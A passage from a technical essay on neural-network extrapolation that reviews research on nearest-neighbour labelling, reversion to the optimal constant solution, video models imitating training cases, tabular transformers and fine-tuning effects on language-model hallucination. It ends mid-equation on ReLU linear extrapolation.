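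If nearest-neighbour labelling were the right default, one could train a network to do it directly. The sub-Voronoi region of a training example contains all the points closer to it than to any training example with a different label. A network that keeps its prediction constant across each of these regions gives every point the same label it gives the nearest training example.

Enforcing this exactly takes a lot of computation, because each region has nearly as many walls as there are training examples with other labels. The paper tried three approximations: using only a random sample of the walls, replacing the region with an ellipsoid, and using a ball that reaches at most halfway to the nearest example with a different label. Here are the results for two held-out CIFAR-10 classes.

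| Training method | Test accuracy, no aeroplanes | NCG accuracy on aeroplanes | Test accuracy, no deer | NCG accuracy on deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0% | 36.2% | 88.6% | 22.2% |
| TRADES | 66.0% | 52.0% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| Ball of varying size | 61.8% | 53.0% | 66.4% | 31.7% |
| Ellipsoid | 61.3% | 47.2% | 48.1% | 40.9% |
| Sampled sub-Voronoi region | 65.8% | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.7% |

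Every method that raised agreement with the nearest neighbour substantially lowered test accuracy, the share of ordinary images from the nine familiar classes that the network labels correctly. For deer, the sampled sub-Voronoi region nearly doubled NCG accuracy, but the network then misclassified more than half of the ordinary test images. The new regions also did not reliably beat TRADES.

The researchers used mostly standard settings and did not try to maximise accuracy, so the unavoidable loss of accuracy is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Yang and colleagues go further and argue that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict, because a classifier with both exists if the classes are separated. They attribute the shortfall to training methods that fit the training images much better than new ones. However, their argument concerns small balls and does not show that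 one can extend constant predictions to the edge of every cell without losing accuracy.

### Corrupted images and the link with correct labels

In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained networks on every class and tested them on damaged images, which still have correct labels. They used 18 kinds of damage for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 15 kinds for the ImageNet subset, each at five strengths, for a total of 255 test sets.

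On all 255 sets, the networks' predictions matched the label of the nearest training example more often than chance. In pixel space, TRADES networks matched it more often than ordinary networks on every set, and on CIFAR-10 they did so 1.35 times as often on average. In feature space the difference almost vanished, and TRADES networks matched it more often on only 42 of the 90 CIFAR-10 sets.

Networks were also more often correct when their label matched the nearest neighbour's. With the strongest Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network correctly labelled 36% of all the images, 66% of those where its label matched the nearest neighbour's, and 27% of the rest. The difference was statistically significant on 87 of the 90 CIFAR-10 sets, and in most cases it remained when the researchers compared images at similar distances from the training set.

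They take this as a sign that high NCG accuracy may be desirable. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because two imperfect classifiers that make partly independent mistakes will usually be right more often when they agree. This doesn't show that a network would improve by copying the nearest neighbour where the two disagree. The robust network was more accurate under noise, with 68% accuracy at the strongest level against 36% for the ordinary network, but robust training changes much else besides agreement with the nearest label.

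### Fewer examples than detection requires

Another practical advantage of the nearest label is that a learner may need far fewer examples to find it than to recognise that an input is OOD. The same paper compares the two tasks in its proof about rarely sampled regions. In the simplest case, positive examples usually come from the interval [1, 2] but, with small probability ε, come from [3, 4]. Negative examples mirror them at [−2, −1] and [−4, −3]. The OOD queries come from [5, 6] and [−6, −5].

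With 32 training examples, a learner has an over 99% chance of having seen both common intervals. A boundary halfway between the two groups then gives every OOD query its nearest label. Detection also needs examples from the rare intervals. If ε is one in a million, a learner with 10,000 examples still has a 99% chance of having seen neither rare interval. For C classes, order C log C examples are enough to find the nearest label, while detection needs at least order C/ε.

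In the theorem, a prediction is right if it matches the nearest label, so the theorem shows that the rule can be easy to carry out but not whether that label is the true one. It also concerns specially constructed distributions. If the classes were interleaved at the edges of the data, finding the nearest label would require examples from the rare regions too.

### Objections to the rule

The most basic objection is that the rule is only as good as its distance metric. Pixel distance to the training data, for example, can be much smaller for a badly faded image than for a clean one. Undamaged CIFAR-10 test images were on average 9.21 units from their closest training image. Strong Gaussian noise raised this average to 10.58, but the most severe loss of contrast cut it to 3.44, presumably because faded images all approach a flat grey.

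In the toy problem, the choice of metric affects the guarantee but not the prediction. On a logarithmic scale, the example at 4 is still the closest to 100.5, at a distance of about 3.22 units. The steepest rise between neighbouring examples on that scale is about 6.95 per unit. If 6.95 is the limit on the rate of change, the true value lies between about −14 and 30. The unit-conversion answer of 201, which was just possible with ordinary distance, is far outside this range.

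A defender of this rule can argue that every default relies on some idea of which inputs are alike, and that naming a metric at least opens that assumption to criticism. Someone who knows the subject can also choose a better metric than pixel distance. In the feature space of the NCG experiments, the 1-nearest-neighbour rule labelled 88% to 89% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as a trained network. This defence works for familiar inputs, but for unfamiliar ones, learned features may discard the differences that matter, as when the dogs in an earlier example had features close to those of cats.

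Another objection is that any known label is wrong for an input from an unseen class, so giving the nearest one only makes the error look orderly. The NCG researchers avoid this objection by presenting their measure as a way to study what networks do, without claiming that a network should score highly on it. The rule itself can be defended on the grounds that some wrong labels do less harm than others. A driver-assistance system that mistakes an unfamiliar kind of truck for a car will usually behave more sensibly than one that mistakes it for a bird.

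This defence works when the system has to choose one of its labels and the distance metric reflects how serious mistakes are. If the system can abstain, treating a large distance to the nearest training example as a warning may be more useful than giving that example's label.

The remaining objection is that the rule ignores changes that matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a network as too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true class changes. It distinguishes this from the mistake in the familiar kind of adversarial example, where the network is too sensitive and changes its answer even though the true class is the same.

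To find mistakes of the second kind, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers of the same length, uses some of them as class scores, and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new image. It looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, where the network's error rate of 29.5% was similar to that of standard classifiers. A related attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 produced the same failure.

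Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label but not for using all of them. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers and penalise the first network whenever the second succeeds.

Those networks were trained in the ordinary way, so their invariance does not come from training them to follow the nearest neighbour. Robust training appears to make it worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to keep their predictions constant within a ball were more vulnerable to errors from excessive invariance than undefended ones. The NCG researchers also cite a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on the trade-off between invariance and sensitivity.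 A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is completely invariant inside each cell, and the cells at the edge of the data extend forever.

One reply is that constant predictions do harm only when the region is too large. If the ball around each image stops halfway to the nearest example of another class, it cannot contain a training example with a different label, but it may still contain pictures that a person would label differently. The 2019 paper describes attacks that found such pictures inside the ball, so the true classes can be closer together than the examples in a dataset suggest. Yang and colleagues say that they measured only the available images and that the full distributions may be closer. The objection therefore limits how far one should extend a label even near the data. Further out, it counts against constant predictions wherever the true class is likely to change.

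### Video models that imitate the closest case

The clearest reports of networks following the nearest example come from video generation, where the correct continuation is sometimes known exactly. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models from scratch on simulated scenes of simple shapes. In one task, a model received the first three frames of a ball moving at constant speed and had to generate the rest. The ball should continue at the same speed, however fast or slow that is.

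Within the training range of speeds and sizes, the largest model in the main comparison had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring tool produced on correct videos. Outside that range, its error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

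Two further experiments suggest that the models were matching new inputs to training videos. In one, the training speeds ran from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0. When a ball started at a speed in the gap between these ranges, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled the training videos. A model that fell back on the average would have favoured speeds near the middle of the gap. In the other experiment, the training videos showed only fast balls, and the researchers added mirror images so that balls moved in both directions. A slow ball moving to the right sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames. The researchers suggest that the model had matched it to a mirrored training video.

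Colour took priority over shape in determining which training example a model matched. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test cases. Similar comparisons gave the order colour, size, velocity, shape, from most to least influential. In effect, the models' measure of similarity gave the most weight to colour, which doesn't affect how a ball moves.

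Imitation did not explain every result. When the training set for colliding balls had a hole in the middle of its range of speeds, errors were small inside the hole and large only outside the convex hull of the training speeds. In the constant-speed experiment, the model also filled in the gap correctly when the gap was narrower. Kang, Yue and colleagues have good evidence of case-based imitation in small models with known training data, under particular conditions. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of such models in robotics, repeats the finding as a general tendency, which is a broader claim than those experiments support.

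*PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested this idea on three publicly available video generators. It used text prompts to request different values of physical quantities such as gravity, then calculated the value implied by the generated motion. If a generator reproduces the nearest familiar case, that value should follow the request within the common range and stay at the edge of the range when the request goes beyond it. Only 8 of the 18 combinations of generator and quantity gave enough usable videos to check. None of the eight fitted this pattern or a return to one fixed default.

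Instead, the motion often depended on the random seed, the number that sets the generator's starting noise. With one seed, the generator CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5 or 15. With another seed, it produced about 7.1. A separate statistical measure supported this explanation in five of the eight combinations.

These results limit how far the imitation finding generalises, but they do not refute it. If a generator's output doesn't match requests even within the common range, testing it cannot reveal how it would extrapolate at the edge of that range. Khanbayov and Kurban also had to estimate which values were common in training, and they used plain synthetic scenes and generators that have newer versions.

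In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of response in ten video models. Within a scene, the rank correlation between the requested gravity and the gravity in the video was between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct simulations. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², the model with the lowest gravity error produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s². Fine-tuning on simulated videos that varied gravity, friction and speed reduced the errors, even on types of interaction left out of the fine-tuning data. So at least some of the failure comes from training data that seldom show what happens when these quantities change.

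## Falling back on the average answer

A predictor can also ignore an unfamiliar input and return the single output that would have done best on the training data as a whole. In the toy problem this is 5, the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8. This method needs a measure of distance between inputs only to decide which inputs are unfamiliar.

### The best constant for each loss

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang and colleagues call this output the optimal constant solution (OCS). It is the output c that minimises the average training loss for a network that cannot see its input:

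$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(c, y_i).$$

For squared error, the optimal constant solution (OCS) is the mean label $\bar{y}$. The derivative of the average of $(c - y_i)^2$ with respect to $c$ is $2(c - \bar{y})$, which is zero at $c = \bar{y}$.

**Gaussian likelihood.** Here the network outputs a mean μ and a variance v, and the loss is $\log v + (y-\mu)^2/v$. Whatever v is, the best μ is the mean label. If S is the average squared distance of the labels from their mean, the remaining loss is $\log v + S/v$, which is smallest at v = S. In the toy problem the OCS has mean 5 and variance (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. (The appendix of the paper prints this variance as the standard deviation.)

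**Cross-entropy.** The network outputs a probability $q_k$ for each class k, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. If a share $p_k$ of the training examples belongs to class k, a constant output has average loss

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k \;=\; -\sum_k p_k \log p_k \;+\; \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The OCS therefore equals the class shares. With 70% cats and 30% dogs, the output (0.7, 0.3) has an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.765 for (0.9, 0.1).

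The OCS depends on the loss, so "the average answer" is a loose name for it. Under absolute error the OCS is the median, which in the toy problem can be any number from 4 to 6. If the last label were 80 instead of 8, the mean would rise to 23 but the median would stay the same. If the model outputs a single class and every mistake counts equally, the OCS is the most common class.

The OCS also depends on how we represent the output. The toy labels average 5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 4.43. The quantity w = y − 9 sin(πx) equals y on all four training pairs, so it also averages 5, but w = 5 at the query means y = 14. Ignoring the input therefore does not solve Goodman's problem, because we still have to choose which quantity to average.

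### The argument and its premises

The case for the OCS depends on two assumptions: unfamiliar inputs carry no usable information about their labels, and those labels occur in the same proportions as in the training data. If both hold, each unfamiliar input has the same spread of possible labels as a randomly chosen training example, so the OCS has the lowest expected loss by definition, apart from sampling error in the training set.

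The argument for the OCS still works if we simply don't know how the unfamiliar inputs relate to their labels. A constant output's average loss depends only on the proportions of the labels, so it is the same whatever that relationship is. The inputs and labels might be unrelated, in which case no predictor beats the best constant. The OCS therefore has the smallest worst-case average loss of any predictor, provided the label proportions stay fixed. This guarantee applies only to the average over many inputs, not to any single input.

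Unfamiliar inputs often carry information. In the noise experiment from the previous section, even the ordinary network correctly labelled 36% of the most heavily damaged CIFAR-10 images. A constant answer would be right on 10%, since the ten classes are equally common, so falling back completely would have lost most of those correct answers.

Moving only partway toward the average answer makes more sense when the evidence is weakened but not worthless. Suppose there is an even chance that a network's learned rule still holds for an odd-looking picture, and that otherwise the picture is uninformative. If the network's output is 0.99 for cat and 70% of training pictures are cats, the best probability under log loss is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.845. As the chance that the rule holds falls to zero, this blend approaches the OCS, which is 0.7 here.

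The premise about label proportions is harder to defend, especially for numerical outputs. If the output depends on the input, shifting the inputs will usually shift the outputs too. In the unit conversion example, items weighing around 100 kilograms have labels around 200, and none has a label near 5.

In classification, the training proportions may reflect how someone collected the data. Benchmark designers often include the same number of images of each class, so the proportions are little guide to what a deployed system will encounter. Suppose a network falls back on its training proportions of 70% cats and 30% dogs, but 90% of the unfamiliar pictures are dogs. Its average log loss is then 1.12, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both classes equal probability. If the proportions could be anything, equal probabilities give the lowest worst-case log loss, because every other output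 gives some class less than an equal share.

Kang and colleagues describe the OCS as "maximally cautious". This description is reasonable for class probabilities when the training classes are fairly balanced, but it can be very misleading for numerical predictions. In the toy problem, the OCS under the Gaussian likelihood puts about 95% of its probability between 0.6 and 9.4, but the unit-conversion answer is 201, which is 88 standard deviations from the mean. A network trained with squared error gives even less indication that it could be wrong, because it returns only the number 5.

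The average answer can also be wrong in every case. If half the drivers in a training set steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average steering angle would take the car into the obstacle.

### A model that returns to its prior

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can have this fallback built in. It treats the values of the unknown function at different inputs as jointly Gaussian. The user supplies a prior mean m and a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together. A common distance-based kernel is

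$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where s² is the prior variance and ℓ is a length scale, the distance over which values remain closely related. If the training labels y contain no noise, the prediction at x has mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}_x^{\top} K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m\mathbf{1}), \qquad v(x) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}_x^{\top} K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x .$$

The matrix K contains the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, and the vector $\mathbf{k}_x$ contains those between x and each training input. As x moves away from the data, every entry of $\mathbf{k}_x$ shrinks to zero. The correction to the prior mean and the reduction in variance then disappear, leaving μ = m and v = s².

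For the toy problem, set m = 5, s² = 5 and ℓ = 1.

| Input x | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (training input) | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 7.26 | 2.55 |
| 6 | 5.55 | 4.85 |
| 7 | 5.05 | 5.00 |
| 100.5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The prediction is almost back to the average answer at three length scales from the last training input. At x = 100.5, the largest kernel value has about 2,000 zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit.

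The model returns to the training average only because m was set to that average. With m = 0, it would return to 0. The prediction also depends on the kernel. With m = 0, a kernel proportional to xx′ and a tiny allowance for noise, the prediction at the query is almost exactly 201. Using a distance-based kernel with a constant mean and variance means assuming that distant inputs are uninformative about each other and that outputs have the same spread everywhere, which are the two premises of the previous argument. The reversion follows from those assumptions, so it isn't evidence for them.

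### What ordinary networks do

Kang and colleagues tested whether ordinary neural networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to fall back on an average answer, even though nobody designs them to. They trained networks on eight datasets and gave them inputs that differed from the training data in various ways.

| Training data | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Images with noise and other artificial damage |
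| ImageNet, reduced to 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Photographs, clip art and other art |
| BREEDS living-17 | New subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by different users |
| SkinLesionPixels, images of skin | Patients from different countries |
| UTKFace, faces with ages | Blurred faces |

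The image networks were ResNets and VGGs, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. For the datasets with classes, some networks learned to classify with cross-entropy and others to predict rewards with squared error. On skin images and faces, the networks used the Gaussian likelihood.

The researchers measured each shift by its OOD score, which reflects how easily a classifier can tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs. For images, the classifier used features from a separate pretrained network. They compared this score with the distance between the tested network's predictions and the OCS, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for probabilities and the mean squared difference for rewards. Each result covered five training runs.

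Predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that minimizes training loss when the input is ignored, as the out-of-distribution (OOD) score rose. This trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and kinds of shift. In a separate illustration on MNIST, a classifier's predicted probabilities for an image of a 6 approached each class's share of the training data as the image was rotated further.

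As inputs moved further from the training data, the Gaussian networks' predicted variance rose towards the variance of the training labels as a whole. This counts against the explanation that unfamiliar inputs simply make every output smaller, which would also move a classifier towards equal probabilities.

This is good evidence of a tendency, but it has limits. Comparing distances to the OCS is fair only if the datasets have similar label proportions, as the paper acknowledges, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when those proportions change. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only the misclassified shifted examples to make the shift stronger. Networks are usually less confident about examples they get wrong, so this selection alone could bring predictions nearer to the OCS.

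Like other separability tests, the OOD score can be high even for inputs that the network handles well. And even if predictions move toward the OCS on average, they may not reach it, and some strange inputs may not get a cautious answer.

### How shrinking features lead to the average

Kang and colleagues propose that the signal from an input far from the training data fades as it passes through the layers, leaving an output close to the optimal constant solution (OCS).

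A layer multiplies its input features φ(x) by a weight matrix W, adds constants b, called biases, and applies a function such as ReLU. The researchers measured the size of Wφ(x) at different layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the later layers, it shrank as they rotated the digits further or added more noise, and the effect grew with depth.

They traced the fading to the direction of the features. Training inputs produce features that lie mostly along the few directions to which W responds strongly. As inputs became less like the training data, a smaller part of their features lay along those directions, so multiplying by W removed more of the signal. The same patterns appeared in a larger network on ImageNet, and in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with and without the usual normalisation layers.

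The researchers then calculated what a network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, leaving only the biases. The result closely matched the OCS for both a classifier and a reward predictor.

The toy problem shows why the constants might have this value. The line y = 2x can also be written as

$$y = 5 + 2(x - 2.5),$$

where 2.5 is the average training input. The constant term is the average label, and the other term is the signal from the input. If the signal faded to zero for unfamiliar inputs, the output would be 5. At x = 100.5, however, the signal is 196 and the output is 201. The mechanism requires strange inputs to produce *small* features, and in a problem with one input number they can produce large ones instead, which is why some networks diverge far from the data.

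The paper supports the mechanism with a theorem in a simplified setting. The networks are two-class ReLU networks without biases, trained on an exponential loss by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and their inputs lie within a ball of radius 1. If the networks are deep and wide enough, training favours weight matrices that each respond almost entirely to a single direction. When the features of the OOD inputs have only a small component along that direction at any one layer, the average size of the final output is at most a constant times that component plus a term that depends on depth. Training inputs, by contrast, must produce large features if the network fits them with a clear margin.

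The theorem assumes its most important step, that OOD features miss the narrow direction. Kang and colleagues expect this because training never adjusts the network on such inputs. The limit on input size also matters because, in a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles the output, so the result cannot extend to inputs that keep growing.

For the constant part, they add a single bias to the last layer. They show that this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (−1 or +1) over the training examples closest to the decision boundary by margin. This matches the OCS if those examples have the same balance of classes as the full training set, but they may not. For example, a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs could have mostly dogs near the boundary.

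### Where the drift fails

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the OCS. One involved adversarial examples for an MNIST classifier. These had a higher OOD score than ordinary digits, but their predictions were further from the OCS and their features were larger throughout the network. The attack searches for changes that affect the output, so it probably pushes the features towards the directions the weights respond to.

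The other exception, which involved no attacker, came from networks that estimate age from faces. Their predictions drifted towards the OCS when the researchers blurred the pictures, but not when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image. More noise produced larger features and higher predicted ages. The researchers are not sure why, but suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

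If that is right, reversion should be more likely when an input lacks the features that drive the network's output. Blur removes the texture the network relies on, whereas impulse noise adds more of it, even though both make pictures unlike the training data. A stranger input may therefore produce a more extreme answer if it contains a familiar cue in exaggerated form. The paper does not claim to predict which shifts will cause reversion or how far it will go.

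### Making the fallback a cautious one

If a network drifts towards the OCS, its designer can choose the training task so that the OCS leads to a sensible action. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with a task in which a system may classify an image or abstain. The system earns +1 for a correct classification, −4 for an incorrect one and 0 for abstaining.

Suppose a network learns to predict the reward of each possible action, and the system takes the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class is correct one time in ten, so its average reward is

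$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5 .$$

The OCS is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. A network that falls back on it will abstain.

An ordinary classifier trained on the same images outputs a probability for each class. Every training image has a correct class, so abstaining is never the right label, and the optimal constant solution is 10% for each class. If the system picks the most probable class, it keeps guessing however strange the input is. The other network abstains on such inputs, although both drift towards their averages in the same way.

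The researchers compared these approaches on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. Both earned similar rewards on ordinary inputs. As the shift increased, the reward predictor abstained more often and the classifier almost never did, so the reward predictor outperformed the classifier by a growing margin. Its rewards also came fairly close to those of an "oracle", a classifier whose probabilities the researchers calibrated on the shifted data and which abstained when its confidence fell below the best threshold.

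The comparison favours the reward predictor somewhat, because the ordinary classifier had no rule for abstaining. With these rewards, guessing is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 80%. A classifier could apply that threshold to its own confidence, and this does not require an oracle. Kang and colleagues' claim that the choice of loss can decide whether the fallback is cautious holds up well. They do not claim to have the best method.

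The rewards and class proportions matter as much as the loss. If 90% of the training pictures are cats, always answering "cat" earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 on average, which is better than abstaining. A reward predictor that fell back on its OCS would call every unfamiliar picture a cat, which would be a good policy only if unfamiliar pictures were also mostly cats. For some pictures, as with the noisy faces, the prediction may not fall back on the OCS at all.

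### Constant predictions in tabular transformers

A prior-fitted network (PFN), such as TabPFN or TabICL, is a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table of labelled rows and an unlabelled query row, it predicts the missing label in a single pass, without changing its weights. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) argue that, in an idealised limit, these networks also give every far input the same prediction.

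Their argument is about attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from the labelled rows. The transformer scores how well each row matches the query, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average.

1. If some rows match the query much better than others, they get most of the weight, and the average depends strongly on the query.
2. If no row matches it better than any other, the weights are nearly equal, and the result is close to a plain average over the whole table.
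3. That plain average does not depend on the query, so all such queries lead to the same features and the same predicted probabilities.

Near the data, a good prior-fitted network should behave differently. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) shows that a predictor whose systematic error vanishes across a rich class of problems must eventually rely only on examples close to the query. A query far from the data has no such examples, so this requirement doesn't determine what the network should predict there.

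The collapse depends on the strong assumption that attention scores are almost equal across all rows, for every attention head and nearly every far input. Nguyen and colleagues call this their most aggressive assumption. They derive the result for a single layer of attention, although the actual networks have many. They also derive it for the limit in which the training and test distributions no longer overlap, which they treat as the end point of a trend.

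A query far from the training data does not necessarily give every row the same score. Suppose two rows score 1 and 2, which gives them weights of 27% and 73%. If a more extreme query multiplies both scores by ten, the second row gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The transformer would then copy from that row instead of averaging over the table. Whether this happens depends on how the network scales its inputs and features.

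The researchers looked for partial collapse in the actual networks by increasing the share of shifted rows in a batch from none to all. They measured how closely the batch's features aligned with those of ordinary rows and how widely the batch's features spread. On Covertype, where the task is to predict forest type under a shift in elevation, alignment fell from 0.939 to 0.537 in TabPFN and from 0.859 to 0.544 in TabICL, while the spread shrank by factors of 2.1 and 1.5, respectively. On Waterbirds, a milder shift in bird pictures, alignment fell by only 1% and 4%.

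These changes are in the predicted direction, but the features lost only half their spread and did not collapse to a point. Rows from a narrow range of elevations might also have less varied features for reasons unrelated to the predicted collapse. A separate theorem in the paper requires shifted features to be nearly at right angles to ordinary ones, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where the researchers estimated it.

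Even in the limit, the collapse argument supports a constant prediction but not necessarily the OCS. The constant is the network's output for the plain average of the table's internal features, and the paper does not prove that this output equals the class shares.

A constant prediction's accuracy on far inputs equals the share of those inputs that have the predicted label. Nguyen and colleagues use this to interpret two contrasting results. On Covertype, accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points, and they point out that forests at the shifted elevations were mostly subalpine species. On Adult Income, where the task is to predict who has a high income, accuracy rose by 9.4 points when the test data shifted to women. High incomes were rarer in that group, so a constant answer of "low income" would be right more often. The researchers did not report that either network had reached a constant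 prediction on these data.

### The average over unfamiliar examples

The average answer that a language model falls back on may come from a small part of its training data. Developers usually train such a model on a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it on examples of the desired task. Some of these examples concern facts that the earlier training barely covered. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that these unfamiliar examples determine how the model later responds to unfamiliar questions.

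Their reasoning is similar to the definition of the OCS. On familiar examples, the model can connect the question to its answer. On unfamiliar ones it has little to connect, but it can still lower its loss by learning which kinds of answer tend to go with them. If $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, the best such "blind guess" is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i)\in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

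where $s_i$ is the target answer or reward. The formula is that of the OCS, with the average restricted to the hard cases. The two can differ widely. Suppose 700 of 1,000 training pictures show cats, but 40 of the 50 that a network cannot interpret show dogs. The OCS gives dogs 30%, while the blind guess gives them 80%.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the model answered it before fine-tuning, with only a few examples in its prompt. Then they changed the answers in the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and kept the other training details fixed.

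One version of the model was trained on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with the correct answers spread evenly across A to D. As the test questions became less familiar, its predictions approached 25% for each letter. In another version's training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, and its predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards those two letters.

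On TriviaQA quiz questions, a model fine-tuned on true answers gave wrong answers more often as questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. As a control, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to training questions at random, and the model gave the reply about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model's behavior therefore depended on which training questions had the labels as well as how many did.

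The same pattern appeared in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a blind guess on a four-option question scored 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed when abstaining scored −3, which is worse than guessing, and increasingly abstained when it scored 0. This resembles the reward experiment with images, except that here the average over unfamiliar training questions determines the fallback.

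Restricting the average to hard cases strengthens the argument for a fallback, because unfamiliar test questions are more likely to resemble unfamiliar training questions than the training set as a whole. This makes the premise about proportions easier to believe, but the premise still needs checking, and it fails if the new questions are unfamiliar for a different reason.

The study also shows how one model's fallback can harm another. Developers often train a separate reward model to score a language model's answers. If most of the unfamiliar examples in the reward model's training data have high scores, it will tend to give high scores to claims it cannot assess, and reinforcement learning may then encourage the language model to invent facts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues therefore trained a "conservative" reward model on answers from the same base model. The base model is often wrong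 about unfamiliar subjects, so its answers about them mostly received low scores.

They compared three ways of training a model to write biographies and summaries of film and book plots.

| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

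The model trained with conservative rewards produced at least as many true facts as the ordinary model and far fewer false ones, so the improvement did not come just from writing less. Its answers about obscure subjects became less detailed.

These results concern questions of the same kind as the fine-tuning examples, but about facts the model did not know, so they don't show what a model will do with an entirely new kind of request. The hypothesis is also clearest for wholly unfamiliar questions, and the researchers leave open how models respond when they know part of the answer. A much larger current model, fine-tuned on many tasks at once, may have several fallbacks, and the study gives no way to tell which one a given question would trigger.

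## Continuing the trend beyond the data

Averaging the labels in the toy problem gives 5, however far the query is from the training data. Continuing the trend gives 201 at x = 100.5 and 2,000,000 at x = 1,000,000. Many ordinary ReLU networks also extrapolate along a straight line outside their training data, though that line may bear little relation to the true rule.

### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

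A network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; w_i x + c_i).$$

Each unit has one kink, at $x = -c_i/w_i$, and is zero on one side and a sloping line on the other. To the right of the last kink, no units switch on or off, so their sum is a straight line. A deeper network divides its input space into a finite number of convex regions and computes one linear function in each. A ray (a half-line from the origin) passes through each region at most once, so it eventually enters a region and never leaves.

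The architecture does not determine which line the network follows far from the data. Suppose a network computes y = 2x and we add the term c · max(0, x − 50). This term is zero at all four training inputs and adds 50.5c at the query, so c = −3.82 changes the answer from 201 to about 8. Any reason to expect 201 from a ReLU network must come from how gradient descent selects among the networks that fit the training data.

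### The neural tangent kernel regime

When gradient descent corrects the output at one training input, it also changes the output everywhere else. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how strongly two inputs are linked in this way:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x),\, \nabla_\theta f(x') \rangle.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ gives how much the output at x responds to a small change in each parameter. If Θ(x, x′) is large, a training step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x a lot.

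In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training. It stays fixed in the NTK regime, an idealised case in which the network is infinitely wide, its random starting parameters have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Training on squared error then gives the same result as a standard statistical method, kernel regression. Averaged over the random starting parameters, the prediction is

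$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y},$$

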